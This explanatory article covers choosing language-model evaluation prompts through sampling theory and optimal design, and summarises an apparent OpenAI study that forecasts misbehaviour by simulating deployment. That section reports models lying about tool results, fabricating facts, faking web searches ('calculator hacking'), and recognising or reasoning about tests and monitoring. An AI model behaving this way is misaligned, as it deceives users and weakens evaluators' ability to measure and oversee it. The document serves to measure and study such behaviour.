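# Choosing evaluation prompts by experimental design to cover a model's deployment inputs

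## What does it mean for a set of test prompts to cover deployment?

Experimental design is the branch of statistics that deals with choosing which measurements to take when only a few are possible. Developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots, face this kind of problem. Before release, they test a model on a set of *prompts*, the texts it responds to. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that such sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of prompts, while deployed models process billions of queries a day. Developers want to draw conclusions about those queries from the test results, and a set of prompts that lets them do so is usually said to "cover" deployment.

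A set of test prompts can cover deployment in several senses, and a set that does so in one sense may not in another. Its average score might be close to the model's average score in deployment, it might include every kind of request, or it might leave no request very different from a tested one. Three families of methods can be used to choose the prompts. Optimal design picks them so that a fitted statistical model makes precise predictions, stratified sampling divides the prompts into groups and draws at random from each, and coreset methods look for a small subset that can stand in for the full set. These methods are designed for different kinds of coverage, so the choice between them depends on what the developer wants to know.

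### Prompts, pool and suite

In a chat product, a prompt x is often more than a single question. In the OpenAI study *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) use everything in a conversation up to and including a user's message as the input, and have the new model write the next reply. The *deployment distribution* P is the probability distribution of the inputs a model will receive in real use. If requests for legal advice make up 2 percent of traffic, P gives them probability 0.02.

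Nobody can write P down, so an evaluator works from a *prompt pool*, a large finite set of N prompts that stands in for P. From the pool the evaluator picks the *suite*, the n prompts on which to run the model and grade the answers, where n is the budget. Williams and colleagues argue that with representative traffic, coverage is largely a matter of simulating enough conversations and auditing them sensitively enough to notice misbehaviour. They had about 1.3 million conversations to analyse. With a budget of 200, the choice of prompts matters a good deal.

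Chance can enter both when the pool is drawn from P and when the suite is drawn from the pool. *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference* (2026) builds its theory on the same two steps, in which a distribution generates the finite population and a sampling design then draws the sample from it. The *New Report* of February 2026 from NIST, the US standards institute, makes a matching distinction between "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on a fixed set of questions, and "generalized accuracy", which is performance on the wider universe of similar questions. Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they account for chance in which questions were included, so two models can differ significantly on the fixed set without differing significantly on the wider universe.

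Experimental design selects a test suite from a pool of prompts, so it cannot correct a pool that misrepresents P. Finding a good pool is a separate problem. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compared two public sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries, and found the benchmark prompts more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. The comparison used ordinary traffic, so it does not show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks, but adding more prompts from the same benchmarks would not close the gap between them and the real queries. A formula for P does not help much by itself either. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) observe in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* that specifying a distribution over conversations does not establish that future conversations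 will follow it, since what users type depends on the interface and on the model's own replies.

### Why each prompt has a failure rate

A *grader* turns an answer into a score. It may be a person, a program or another language model with written instructions, and in the simplest case it gives 1 if the answer shows the behaviour in question and 0 if not. The *behaviour function* f(x) is the expected score when the model answers prompt x. One might expect f(x) to be either 0 or 1, since the model either complies with a harmful request or refuses it. But a language model normally picks each next piece of text at random from a list of weighted options, so the same prompt can bring a refusal on Monday and compliance on Tuesday. With a 0-or-1 grader, f(x) is therefore a probability:

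f(x) = Pr(the grader marks the answer 1, given prompt x).

Jones and colleagues call this the *elicitation probability* and find that it is small but non-zero for many prompts, including jailbreak attempts that the model nearly always refuses.

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, put 876 harmful requests to four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, 20 times each, varying the random seed and the temperature (the setting that controls how randomly the model picks each token). For 18 to 28 percent of prompts, depending on the model, the grader's verdict varied between refusal, partial compliance and full compliance. Even at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most likely token, the verdict varied for 5 to 12 percent. Larsen attributes this remaining variation to rounding differences in the hardware and to noise in the grader. Two grader models agreed on only 89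 percent of labels. The percentages may not hold for larger models, but at any model size, a measured f(x) is the probability that the particular grader used marks a failure.

The failure rate also depends on what counts as a failure. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), the open model GPT-OSS produced gibberish in 6.1 percent of its answers at temperature zero. Google's Gemma produced essentially none, but failed to refuse 14.1 percent of the time. Counting gibberish as failure therefore raises GPT-OSS's failure rate but leaves Gemma's essentially unchanged.

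The randomness in the answers adds to the randomness in the choice of prompts. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, writes each score as the prompt's own mean plus a random part. If the evaluator draws n prompts independently and collects K answers to each, the variance of the suite's average score is

(Var[f(x)] + E[σ²(x)] / K) / n,

where σ²(x) is the variance of a single answer's score. Extra answers shrink only the term with σ². In Miller's worked case, with f spread evenly between 0 and 1, a second answer per prompt cuts the variance by a third, and no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds. The rest comes from which prompts are in the suite.

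Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to eliminate σ², because doing so changes f. An evaluator who wants to measure performance in deployment therefore has to test at the deployment settings. For example, on a true/false test where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 1/3 to 1 across questions, the average score is 2/3 at the normal temperature and 3/4 at zero.

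### A four-group example

In an invented example deployment, the pool holds 10,000 prompts in four groups, in proportion to their traffic. A group's failure rate is the average of f(x) over its prompts.

| Group | Share of traffic | Prompts in pool | True failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 7,000 | 1% |
| B | 20% | 2,000 | 5% |
| C | 9% | 900 | 10% |
| D | 1% | 100 | 40% |
| All | 100% | 10,000 | 3.0% |

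The evaluator can see which group each prompt belongs to, does not know the failure rates, and can afford to test 200 prompts.

### What the evaluator may want to know

The most common target is the average of f over P, here 3.0 percent. Multiplying this average by the number of queries gives the expected number of incidents. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference* uses the average this way, as a first-order approximation that leaves out users who adapt to the model or attack it.

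An average can look fine even when results are terrible for one group, as they are for group D. So an evaluator may want to estimate the rate in each of the four groups from the same 200 tests. A more ambitious goal is to predict f(x) for every prompt in the pool, including the 9,800 that nobody will run. An evaluator may also want to know the worst case. Most of the confusion is about this goal, because people use "worst case" to mean at least three different things.

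**The largest uncertainty at any prompt.** Suppose the evaluator fits a statistical model to the suite's scores and uses it to predict f at every prompt. Each prediction has a *prediction variance*. Under G-optimality, a criterion from classical design theory, the evaluator chooses the test prompts that minimize the largest of these variances.

**The highest failure rate in any group** is 40 percent in the example, from group D. This reading is familiar from machine learning, where Sagawa and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, train models to do well on their worst group. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) explains that the worst possible mixture of the groups puts all its weight on a single group. A ceiling on the worst group's failure rate is therefore also a ceiling on the average rate, however the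 traffic shares change, as long as each group keeps the same kind of prompts. This protects only the groups that someone has defined.

**The single worst prompt.** The worst prompt's failure rate is the maximum of f(x), which group rates do not determine. Group C's 10 percent failure rate could mean that every prompt in it fails one time in ten, or that 90 prompts always fail and the other 810 never do. Jones and colleagues study the maximum over the queries that actually arrive, which tends to grow as more arrive. They also define an *aggregate risk*, the chance of at least one failure anywhere in deployment, which matters most when a single failure would be catastrophic. Even if every prompt fails only once in a million answers, the chance of at least one failure across a million independent queries is about 63 percent.

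A test suite can bound an evaluator's uncertainty about a model without bounding the harm the model may do. An evaluator may know to within a percentage point that a certain prompt draws a dangerous answer 40 percent of the time, and the model is still dangerous. In an ordinary linear model with equal noise at every prompt, the prediction variance depends on the noise level and on which prompts are in the suite, not on the scores. The evaluator could work out where the variance peaks before the AI model had answered anything, so it gives no information about how the AI model behaves. Mukundan and colleagues make the same distinction in regulation, between how well the evidence supports a claim and what happens if an institution relies on it. To get from a bound on uncertainty to a bound on harm, the evaluator needs the graded answers and a margin of error that allows for the fitted model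 being wrong.

### Two grounds for speaking about untested prompts

Survey statisticians have argued for most of a century about what justifies drawing conclusions about unobserved cases, such as the 9,800 prompts that the model never answered. They have two answers.

One is a model that links the units. Royall, in *The Model Based (Prediction) Approach to Finite Population Sampling Theory*, gives the example of 32 hospitals that discharged 3.1 patients per bed in a month. One would then guess that another hospital, with 400 beds, discharged 1,240 patients. The guess is reasonable if that hospital is like those in the sample, but questionable if it is in France. Royall adds that the guess for a French hospital would be just as questionable if the sample had been drawn at random and happened to include no French hospitals.

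For prompts, a *feature map* φ(x) takes the place of the number of beds. It describes each prompt by d numbers, such as group labels or a text embedding (a list of numbers that a neural network computes so that similar texts get similar lists). The simplest linking model is linear, f(x) ≈ φ(x)ᵀβ, with the coefficients β estimated from the suite. Whether the features predict behaviour has to be tested. Larsen used crude features, such as word count, average word length and the number of alarming words, to predict which prompts would get unstable verdicts, and scored 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

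A model can also help evaluators decide what to test. Under Royall's hospital model, the sample with the smallest variance contains only the largest hospitals. Royall warns against using that sample because it gives a biased total if the true line does not pass through zero. A sample whose average size matches the population's does not have this bias. The *misspecification* is the part of f(x) that no model on the chosen features can represent, and testing more prompts does not necessarily fix it. *Sample survey theory and methods* notes that estimates based on a wrong model can perform poorly even in large samples.

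The other ground is random selection with known probabilities. Here, as Gregoire, in *Design-based and model-based inference in survey sampling*, explains, the population is fixed and only the sample is random. Each prompt i has an *inclusion probability* πᵢ, its known chance of entering the suite; in a simple random sample every πᵢ is n/N. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which *Machine learning methods for finite population parameter estimation in survey sampling* (2026) sets out, divides each observed score by its inclusion probability:

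estimate = (1/N) Σ sᵢ / πᵢ, summed over the suite.

A prompt with a 1 in 50 chance of selection is weighted as fifty prompts. In general, each prompt is selected with probability πᵢ and given weight 1/πᵢ. These cancel when the estimate is averaged over all the suites that could have been drawn, which gives the pool's true average. This result doesn't depend on the features or the shape of f. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) proves the same for language-model tests that draw prompts at random within groups, for any grouping and any split of the budget that gives each group at least one prompt.

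The guarantee requires every prompt to have some chance of selection. *The potential for citizen science to produce reliable and useful information*, an ecology paper, states that the inference applies only to units whose probability of selection is above zero. Nor does the inference tell an evaluator how the model will handle any particular untested prompt. The guarantee also concerns the average over many imaginary suites, so it may offer little reassurance to an evaluator with one small suite. Little (2022), in *Bayes, buttressed by design-based ideas, is the best overarching paradigm*, points out that the textbook interval for a proportion performs very poorly in small samples when the true value is near 0 or 1, and a safety evaluator hopes for failure rates near 0.

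*Finite Population Identification and Design-Based Sensitivity Analysis* (2025) notes that inference from random selection is called "design-based" or "randomization" inference, and that the rival approach is called "model-based" or "superpopulation" inference. The "design" in "design-based" is the sampling plan. Optimal *experimental* design shares the word but usually gets its guarantees from a model, so "randomisation-based" is a less confusing label for inference from random selection.

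Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, shows that the two schools can arrive at the same formula for an average, with nearly the same variance when hundreds of graded items come from a pool of many thousands. They still disagree about whether an interval is for the average over the fixed pool or over the distribution the pool came from.

Random selection alone can justify estimates of the average and the group rates. Predictions for individual untested prompts need a model, as does any statement about the largest prediction variance. At this budget, random selection can't establish how bad the single worst prompt is unless the evaluator assumes something about the tail of f, since all 200 answers could be harmless even if one of the other 9,800 prompts is disastrous. An evaluator can still fit a model to a randomly chosen suite. But if an optimiser picks the 200 prompts outright,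 the other 9,800 have no chance of selection, so every statement about them depends on the model being right.

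## Where do prompts that represent deployment come from?

No selection method can correct a pool of prompts that misrepresents deployment, so any claim of coverage depends on how well the pool represents deployment. The pool can also change the result of a comparison between models. Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, scored ten models on 500 random queries from public chat logs, then on queries from those logs sorted into 143 kinds of work. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b tied for first place on the random queries but clearly led on the sorted ones.

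An evaluator can build a pool of prompts from a developer's own traffic, public chat logs, prompts written by language models, or existing benchmarks, but each source leaves out some deployment inputs.

### The developer's own traffic

Recent conversations with the product are usually the closest thing to P, but only the developer has them, and it can use only some of them. For a deployment simulation study, Williams and colleagues took ChatGPT conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with file attachments, and API traffic (requests sent by other companies' software). Requests from an insurer that processes claims through the API, for example, would be missing from this pool.

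Traffic also shows only what people do with current models. Anthropic's Economic Index reports what people use its model Claude for. According to Wan and colleagues, the January 2026 edition reports usage for only 17.2 percent of the work tasks in O\*NET, the US Labor Department's catalogue of occupations. This gap doesn't matter much for forecasting next month's traffic, since tasks that nobody brings to the model have little probability under P. It matters more if the new model is good enough that people start using it for those tasks.

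### Public chat logs

Evaluators outside the company have to find conversations elsewhere, and many use WildChat. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, describe it as a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its creators offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in exchange for consent to publish the chats. LMSYS-Chat-1M is about as large. According to *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026), its conversations were with 25 models on two public sites, one of them Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare answers from anonymous models.

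Visitors to Chatbot Arena mostly want to try out models, and their prompts reflect this. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) describes the LMSYS conversations as shorter than WildChat's, with more edge cases and ill-defined tasks, and WildChat as closer to users' real needs. WildChat also has gaps. In a random sample of about 100,000 of its conversations, Sheahan and Carroll found that about 67 percent had at most two user messages and 3 percent were just a greeting. They also expected that people who volunteer their chats for publication might avoid sensitive subjects. And the chats predate most of today's work with *agents*, models that carry out long tasks using tools such as a browser or a code editor.

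Even millions of conversations can contain few usable examples of some tasks. Wan and colleagues searched 4.5 million conversations from WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M and Chatbot Arena for examples of O\*NET's 2,087 "detailed work activities", such as developing instructional materials. They found at least 50 usable queries for only 143 activities, or 6.9 percent. The search cost about $768. They estimate that spending 300 times as much would raise the figure to 38.6 percent, which would still leave most activities with fewer than 50 queries.

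### Prompts written by language models

To fill the gaps, Wan and colleagues had a language model write the missing queries. Asking for them directly gave poor results, so they had GPT-5-mini play a worker in a given occupation, answering an interviewer's questions about how much time AI could save on a task. The procedure looks first for a query that would justify the largest possible saving, then tries smaller savings if it finds none. Another model checks that a real worker might send the query and that the query contains everything needed to answer it. This produced queries for all 2,087 activities.

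For 20 activities with both real and synthetic queries, model scores on the two sets had an average rank correlation of 0.67. Synthetic queries are therefore some guide to which models are better at a kind of work, but this doesn't show that they would give the right failure rates. The comparison also requires real queries, and evaluators most need synthetic queries for activities that have no real ones. A synthetic pool also doesn't show what share of traffic each activity makes up. Its author decides how many prompts to write for each activity, so an average over the pool reflects that decision unless the author gets the traffic shares from another source.

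### Existing benchmarks

In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) used a language model to match tasks from 43 agent benchmarks to O\*NET categories. The tasks were heavily concentrated in computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6 percent of US employment. Management made up 1.4 percent of the examples and law 0.3 percent, although most of the work in both fields is digital. Wang and colleagues think benchmark builders favour tasks that are easy to specify and check. *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities* (2025) similarly suggests that benchmarks lean towards tasks easier to score automatically.

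The distribution of jobs differs from the distribution of deployment inputs, though. Programmers use AI a great deal, and Wan and colleagues report that modifying software is among the most frequent work activities in Anthropic's usage data. A benchmark collection that over-represents programming compared with the job market may therefore be closer to current traffic than it looks.

In *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change*, Liu, Xie and Jiang (2026) compared about 6,000 climate questions that people had asked chatbots with about 3,000 from ClimaQA, a benchmark that language models generated from textbooks. Atmospheric science's share of the benchmark was about 63 percentage points larger than its share of the real questions. About 60 percent of the benchmark questions were fact lookups, roughly 40 percentage points more than among the real questions. Real users more often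 wanted advice or help writing something. These differences in question type remained within atmospheric science alone, so rebalancing the benchmark's topics would not remove them. The study covers one family of benchmarks in one field, but the mix of topics was very similar across its three sources of real questions.

Counting the categories that benchmarks touch can hide this sort of mismatch. The 43 agent benchmarks touch 85.4 percent of the skills in Wang and colleagues' classification but only 56.5 percent of the work domains. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) sorts 452 public benchmarks into O\*NET's 41 general work activities and finds at least one benchmark for 24 of them. Those 24 include controlling machines and processes, which has a single benchmark.

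### Simulating a deployment from old conversations

Williams and colleagues tested how well old traffic works as a pool of prompts. Before OpenAI releases a model X, the team picks user messages uniformly at random from recent conversations with the current model, Y. X then writes the next reply to each *prefix*, which is the conversation up to and including the chosen message. Graders check the replies for a given misbehaviour, and the share that show it is the forecast of how often X will show it after release. Once X is out, the team runs the same graders on its real traffic and compares the result with the forecast.

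The study's 1.3 million conversations came from four successive models, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. A grader model checked the last reply of each conversation for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involved disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing facts or lying about the results of using a tool.

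The team compared its forecasts with two simpler ones. The *previous-rate* forecast is that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. The other is based on "challenging prompts", which are real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. OpenAI already used these prompts in its safety reports. The challenging-prompts forecast was available for nine of the disallowed-content categories. For GPT-5.4, the team registered three hypotheses in advance: that simulation would beat the previous-rate forecast, that it would beat the challenging prompts, and that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in more than about 0.003 percent of the traffic.

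Simulation was good at predicting whether a misbehaviour would become more or less common. Where both methods were available and the real rate changed at least 1.5-fold, simulation got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases (92 percent), against 7 of 13 (54 percent) for the challenging prompts. Three of the challenging prompts' six misses were in the extremism category, where no model failed on the prompts, so they predicted no change. Excluding extremism narrows the gap considerably, to 9 of 10 cases for simulation and 7 of 10 for the challenging prompts.

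The forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, across 60 forecasts for three models. However, forecasts could miss by a factor of two in every category and still correlate strongly, because some misbehaviours are so much more common than others. In GPT-5.4's traffic, the rarest occurred about 2 times per 100,000 replies and the most common 322 times. OpenAI's summary of the study, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), gives a median error of 1.5-fold.

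For GPT-5.4, simulation did not beat the previous-rate forecast overall. The team scored each forecast by how improbable it made the observed counts, and the simulation's average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66 for the hypothesis that it would be better). It won in 8 of the 11 categories that had changed at least 1.5-fold, but in only 3 of the 9 that had changed less. Some of its forecasts were excellent and others were poor, as these rates per 100,000 replies show:

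| Misbehaviour | Simulation's forecast for GPT-5.4 | Previous rate (GPT-5.2) | Actual rate (GPT-5.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 25.0 | 15.9 |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 267.7 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 11.0 | 35.2 |

In *calculator hacking*, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched. The forecast rate of this behavior was 21 times too low, and the previous rate was a better predictor.

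Simulation beat the challenging prompts on rates (p = 0.047), but Williams and colleagues say this result should not count as confirmatory. Their first forecasts, registered before GPT-5.4's release, gave p = 0.13. After the release, but before looking at the outcomes, they improved the simulation and registered new forecasts. After seeing the outcomes, they found and corrected two errors in the baselines that had favoured simulation.

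The hypothesis about new misbehaviours held up, assuming the team's automated audit catches anything that appears at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations. The audit would also have caught calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model that introduced it. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviours rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages.

#### What caused the errors

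A forecast can be wrong because users send the new model different conversations than they sent the old one, or because the simulated setting differs from the real product. To separate these causes, the team had GPT-5.4 answer prefixes from its own real traffic. Because these prefixes come from conversations users had with GPT-5.4, any remaining difference from its real misbehaviour rates comes from the setting. The team then isolated the effect of the prefixes by comparing these replies with GPT-5.4's replies to prefixes from GPT-5.2's traffic.

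Differences between the test setting and the real one caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect copy of the real setting, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold. The team suspects the main cause was generating replies with different software from the real product's, a problem it has since fixed.

This supports using old traffic as a source of prompts, at least over short periods. The models were released months apart and had broadly similar uses, and Williams and colleagues warn against expecting the same result when a model gains a major new ability. Fresher traffic may be better, because misbehaviour rates often varied more within a single model's deployment than between successive models, although changes to the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) make that comparison less clear.

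#### The same test with public chats

The team repeated the exercise with 100,000 WildChat conversations instead of OpenAI's own. The average error was 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for recent traffic, which is respectable given that the WildChat conversations were two or three years old. On the simpler question of which of two models would misbehave less, predictions from WildChat were correct 63.9 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

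WildChat did much worse on misbehaviour involving tools and long tasks. In a companion analysis that included more models, Sheahan and Carroll found raw errors about 37 times larger in the six categories most relevant to agents than in the others. In writing about models that work for long periods, OpenAI likewise argues that an evaluation should match the distribution and length of real tasks.

### Prompts that look like tests

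A prompt can also misrepresent deployment by looking like a test. Models can often distinguish tests from real use (*evaluation awareness*) and may behave differently as a result. The measured f(x) is then correct for the test prompt but a poor estimate of its value for the prompt a user would send.

In the first of three measurements with GPT-5.2, Williams and colleagues showed complete conversations to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each was real or a test. It labelled 5.4 percent of real conversations as tests, 5.1 percent of simulated ones, and at least 98.9 percent of those from every group of traditional evaluations. Its reasoning suggested that it relied on obvious cues such as exam-style questions. These results show what the model can tell when asked, but not whether it would consider the question unprompted.

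The team also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was undergoing an alignment evaluation. These appeared in 0.018 percent of real conversations and in 1.2 to 26.8 percent of samples from traditional alignment tests. The third measure was *metagaming*, any reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor the model. It appeared in 0.12 percent of real conversations and in 0.84 to 76 percent of samples from traditional tests. On all three measures, the rate in simulated conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real ones.

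Real conversations can look like tests too. When the detector misclassified one as a test, the user was often trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork. LMSYS-Chat-1M may contain many such conversations, because people often visit Chatbot Arena to try out models.

Deployment inputs are harder to simulate for agents, because they include files, websites and tool outputs. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the evaluation is meant to predict, so OpenAI has another language model simulate the tools. In its first experiments, a judge model saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and tried to pick the real one. It initially picked the simulated one only 11.6 percent of the time. The team then gave the simulator the original conversation, a copy of the code, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to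 network services. This raised the figure to 49.5 percent, close to the 50 percent expected if the judge were guessing.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6 percent of them, compared with 2.8 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0.76 percent in the original traffic. Several models had produced that traffic, so some of the gap between it and Astra's simulated runs may come from Astra's greater tendency to reason about being tested, rather than from flaws in the simulation. OpenAI also found nearly identical metagaming rates in real and simulated tasks. Astra received 53 percent fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol, and about 57 percent fewer on tasks where neither model's reasoning mentioned a test, so stated awareness of testing doesn't explain Astra's better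 score.

### Correcting for a shift in traffic

If an evaluator knows how deployment differs from the pool, weights can correct for some of the difference. Let Q be the distribution that the pool came from. The *density ratio*

w(x) = P(x) / Q(x)

is the number of times more common prompt x is in deployment than in the pool. The average of w(x)f(x) over Q equals the average of f(x) over P, as long as Q(x) is above zero wherever P(x) is. The evaluator can therefore draw a suite at random from the pool, multiply each score by its weight, and take the average.

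In the four-group example, suppose that group D, which fails 40 percent of the time, grows from 1 to 10 percent of traffic, and group A shrinks from 70 to 61 percent. The true failure rate rises from 3.0 to 6.5 percent. Prompts from D now get a weight of 10, prompts from A a weight of 0.87, and the rest a weight of 1. The weighted average is unbiased, but a random suite of 200 prompts will contain only about two from D, and a single failure there moves the estimate by five percentage points. The suite also has a 13 percent chance of containing no prompts from D.

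Statisticians often express this cost as an *effective sample size*:

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ², summed over the suite.

Here it comes to about 110, so weighting seems equivalent to losing almost half of the 200 tests. The actual loss is larger because the formula doesn't account for the scores, and in this example the largest weights fall on the prompts that fail most. The weighted estimate is about as noisy as a plain average over 29 prompts drawn directly from the new traffic. Testing more prompts from group D initially would avoid much of this loss, which is one reason to use stratified sampling.

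The evaluator also has to estimate the weights. If the pool has labelled groups, each prompt's weight can be its group's share of traffic divided by that group's share of the pool. An outside evaluator might take traffic shares from published statistics such as Anthropic's index. Otherwise, the evaluator can train a classifier to distinguish deployment prompts from pool prompts. If it is trained on equal numbers of each and gives a prompt probability c of coming from deployment, the estimated weight is c / (1 − c). This requires a sample of deployment prompts, but not graded answers to them. Both methods assume that the model fails equally often, on average, on pool and deployment prompts with the same label or features.

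Weighting cannot make up for prompts that are missing from the pool, because they have no scores to weight. Suppose a share ε of deployment consists of requests unlike anything in the pool, and the model's failure rate on everything else is m. Without further assumptions, the overall failure rate could be anywhere from (1 − ε)m to (1 − ε)m + ε. If m is 3 percent and ε is 5 percent, the range is 2.85 to 7.85 percent. Testing more prompts from the pool gives a better estimate of m but doesn't narrow the range.

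This is probably why WildChat did so badly on agent-like misbehaviour. Even if an evaluator gave all the weight to its longest chats, they would still not contain hundreds of tool calls. Similarly, the 143 activities for which Wan and colleagues found enough real queries account for only 31.3 percent of the Claude usage they could classify. Those activities include writing code but not modifying existing software. Results on the first may well carry over to the second, but relying on that requires assuming a model that links them.

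## What do the optimal design criteria minimise?

Optimal design assumes a statistical model, usually linear, that links the prompts, and looks for the suite of prompts that lets the evaluator fit that model most precisely. There are several ways to measure precision, and the best suite by one measure can be poor by another.

### From scores to prediction variance

Assume for now that the linear model is exactly right, so that f(x) = φ(x)ᵀβ. The score on tested prompt xᵢ is then

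sᵢ = φ(xᵢ)ᵀβ + εᵢ.

The noise εᵢ comes from randomness in the model's answer and in the grading. In the classical theory, it has mean zero and the same variance σ² at every prompt, and is uncorrelated between tests.

Let aᵢ be the share of the n tests that go to prompt i. The *information matrix* is

M = Σ aᵢ φ(xᵢ)φ(xᵢ)ᵀ.

An evaluator who estimates β by least squares, the standard method for linear models, gets errors with covariance matrix (σ²/n)M⁻¹. The prediction at any prompt x, tested or not, is φ(x)ᵀ times the estimate of β, so its prediction variance is

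(σ²/n) · v(x), where v(x) = φ(x)ᵀM⁻¹φ(x).

The factor σ²/n depends on the noise and the budget, so the design can improve only the *normalised variance* v(x), which depends on how the tests are allocated across prompts. In the simplest case, φ(x) is the number 1 for every prompt. Then M = 1 and v(x) = 1, and the prediction variance is σ²/n, the same as for a plain average.

M has an inverse only if the suite includes at least d prompts whose feature vectors are linearly independent. Two hundred prompts are therefore too few to fit a linear model on a text embedding of 1,000 numbers, unless the evaluator makes further assumptions about β.

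### The criteria

M⁻¹ is a matrix, so an evaluator who wants to make it small must first reduce it to a single number. *Optimal experimental design* (Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk, 2024) surveys the ways of doing this. The statistician Jack Kiefer gave the criteria their letters in the 1950s.

| Criterion | Quantity to minimise | Evaluation goal |
|---|---|---|
| D | Determinant of M⁻¹, which sets the volume of the confidence region for β | A good fit overall |
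| A | Trace of M⁻¹, the sum of the coefficients' variances | Precise individual coefficients, such as group failure rates |
| E | Largest eigenvalue of M⁻¹, the variance of the worst-estimated combination of coefficients | No badly estimated contrast between features |
| G | Largest v(x) over all prompts | A limit on the uncertainty at every prompt |
| V (or I) | Average v(x) over P | Good predictions for typical traffic |
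| c | cᵀM⁻¹c, the variance of one chosen combination cᵀβ | A single figure, such as the overall failure rate |

For the overall failure rate, c is the average feature vector over P.

A- and E-optimal suites can change when a feature changes units, for example if the evaluator measures prompt length in thousands of words instead of words. This makes them awkward for features whose scale is arbitrary. Huan and colleagues note that D-optimal designs do not have this problem. G- and V-optimal designs also avoid it, because the feature's coefficient rescales to match and every prediction stays the same.

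Of the two prediction criteria, only V-optimality uses P. Let H be the average of φ(x)φ(x)ᵀ over P. The average normalised variance is then the trace of HM⁻¹, as Pronzato (2008) shows in *Optimal experimental design and some related control problems*. An evaluator can calculate H from the whole pool without grading any answers.

G-optimality depends on which prompts are in the pool but not on how common they are. This protects an evaluator who doesn't trust the traffic shares. However, *Design choice and machine learning model performances* (2022) rejects G-optimality when the aim is good prediction throughout the input region, because lowering the largest prediction variance tends to raise the variance over much of the rest of the region.

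### Why D- and G-optimality coincide

D-optimality concerns the coefficients and G-optimality concerns the predictions, so one might expect them to lead to different suites. Kiefer and Wolfowitz (1960), in *The Equivalence of Two Extremum Problems*, proved that they lead to the same one, provided that the noise is constant and the shares aᵢ can be any fractions that add up to 1. Their theorem says that these three statements are equivalent:

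1. The shares maximise the determinant of M (D-optimality).
2. The shares minimise the largest v(x) (G-optimality).
3. The largest v(x) equals d, the number of features.

The average of v(x) over the suite, with each prompt weighted by its share of the tests, is the trace of M⁻¹M, which is d. The largest v(x) therefore can't be below d for any suite.

Moving a tiny fraction t of the tests to a prompt x changes the logarithm of the determinant of M at the rate v(x) − d per unit of t. If the suite is D-optimal, no such move can increase the determinant, so v(x) is at most d at every prompt. The largest v(x) is at least d for any suite, so here it equals d, and no suite can do better on the G criterion.

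The converse also holds. If v(x) is at most d everywhere, no small move increases the determinant. The logarithm of the determinant is a concave function of the shares, so it has no separate local peaks, and a suite that no small move can improve is the best overall.

An evaluator can use this result to bound the uncertainty before running any tests. Under the best design, the prediction variance is at most σ²d/n at every prompt in the pool. A 0-or-1 score has a variance of at most 1/4, so with 10 features and 200 tests, the standard error at the worst prompt is at most 0.5 × √(10/200), or about 11 percentage points. Guaranteeing a standard error of one percentage point would take 25,000 tests. The bound is the same for a pool of 10,000 prompts or ten million, but it holds only if the linear model is right. It is also loose for failure rates of 1 percent.

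The theorem also lets an evaluator check how close a suite is to optimal without knowing the best design. No design can get the largest v(x) below d, so a suite whose largest v(x) is 1.05d is within 5 percent of the best possible value.

#### Which prompts get tests

The feature vectors that satisfy φᵀM⁻¹φ ≤ d fill an ellipsoid. Pronzato explains that for a D-optimal design this is the smallest ellipsoid centred at the origin that contains every feature vector in the pool. The design tests only prompts on the ellipsoid's surface, even if prompts in the interior make up most of the traffic. A D-optimal suite therefore consists of extreme prompts, whose scores give more precise estimates of the model's coefficients than those of ordinary prompts.

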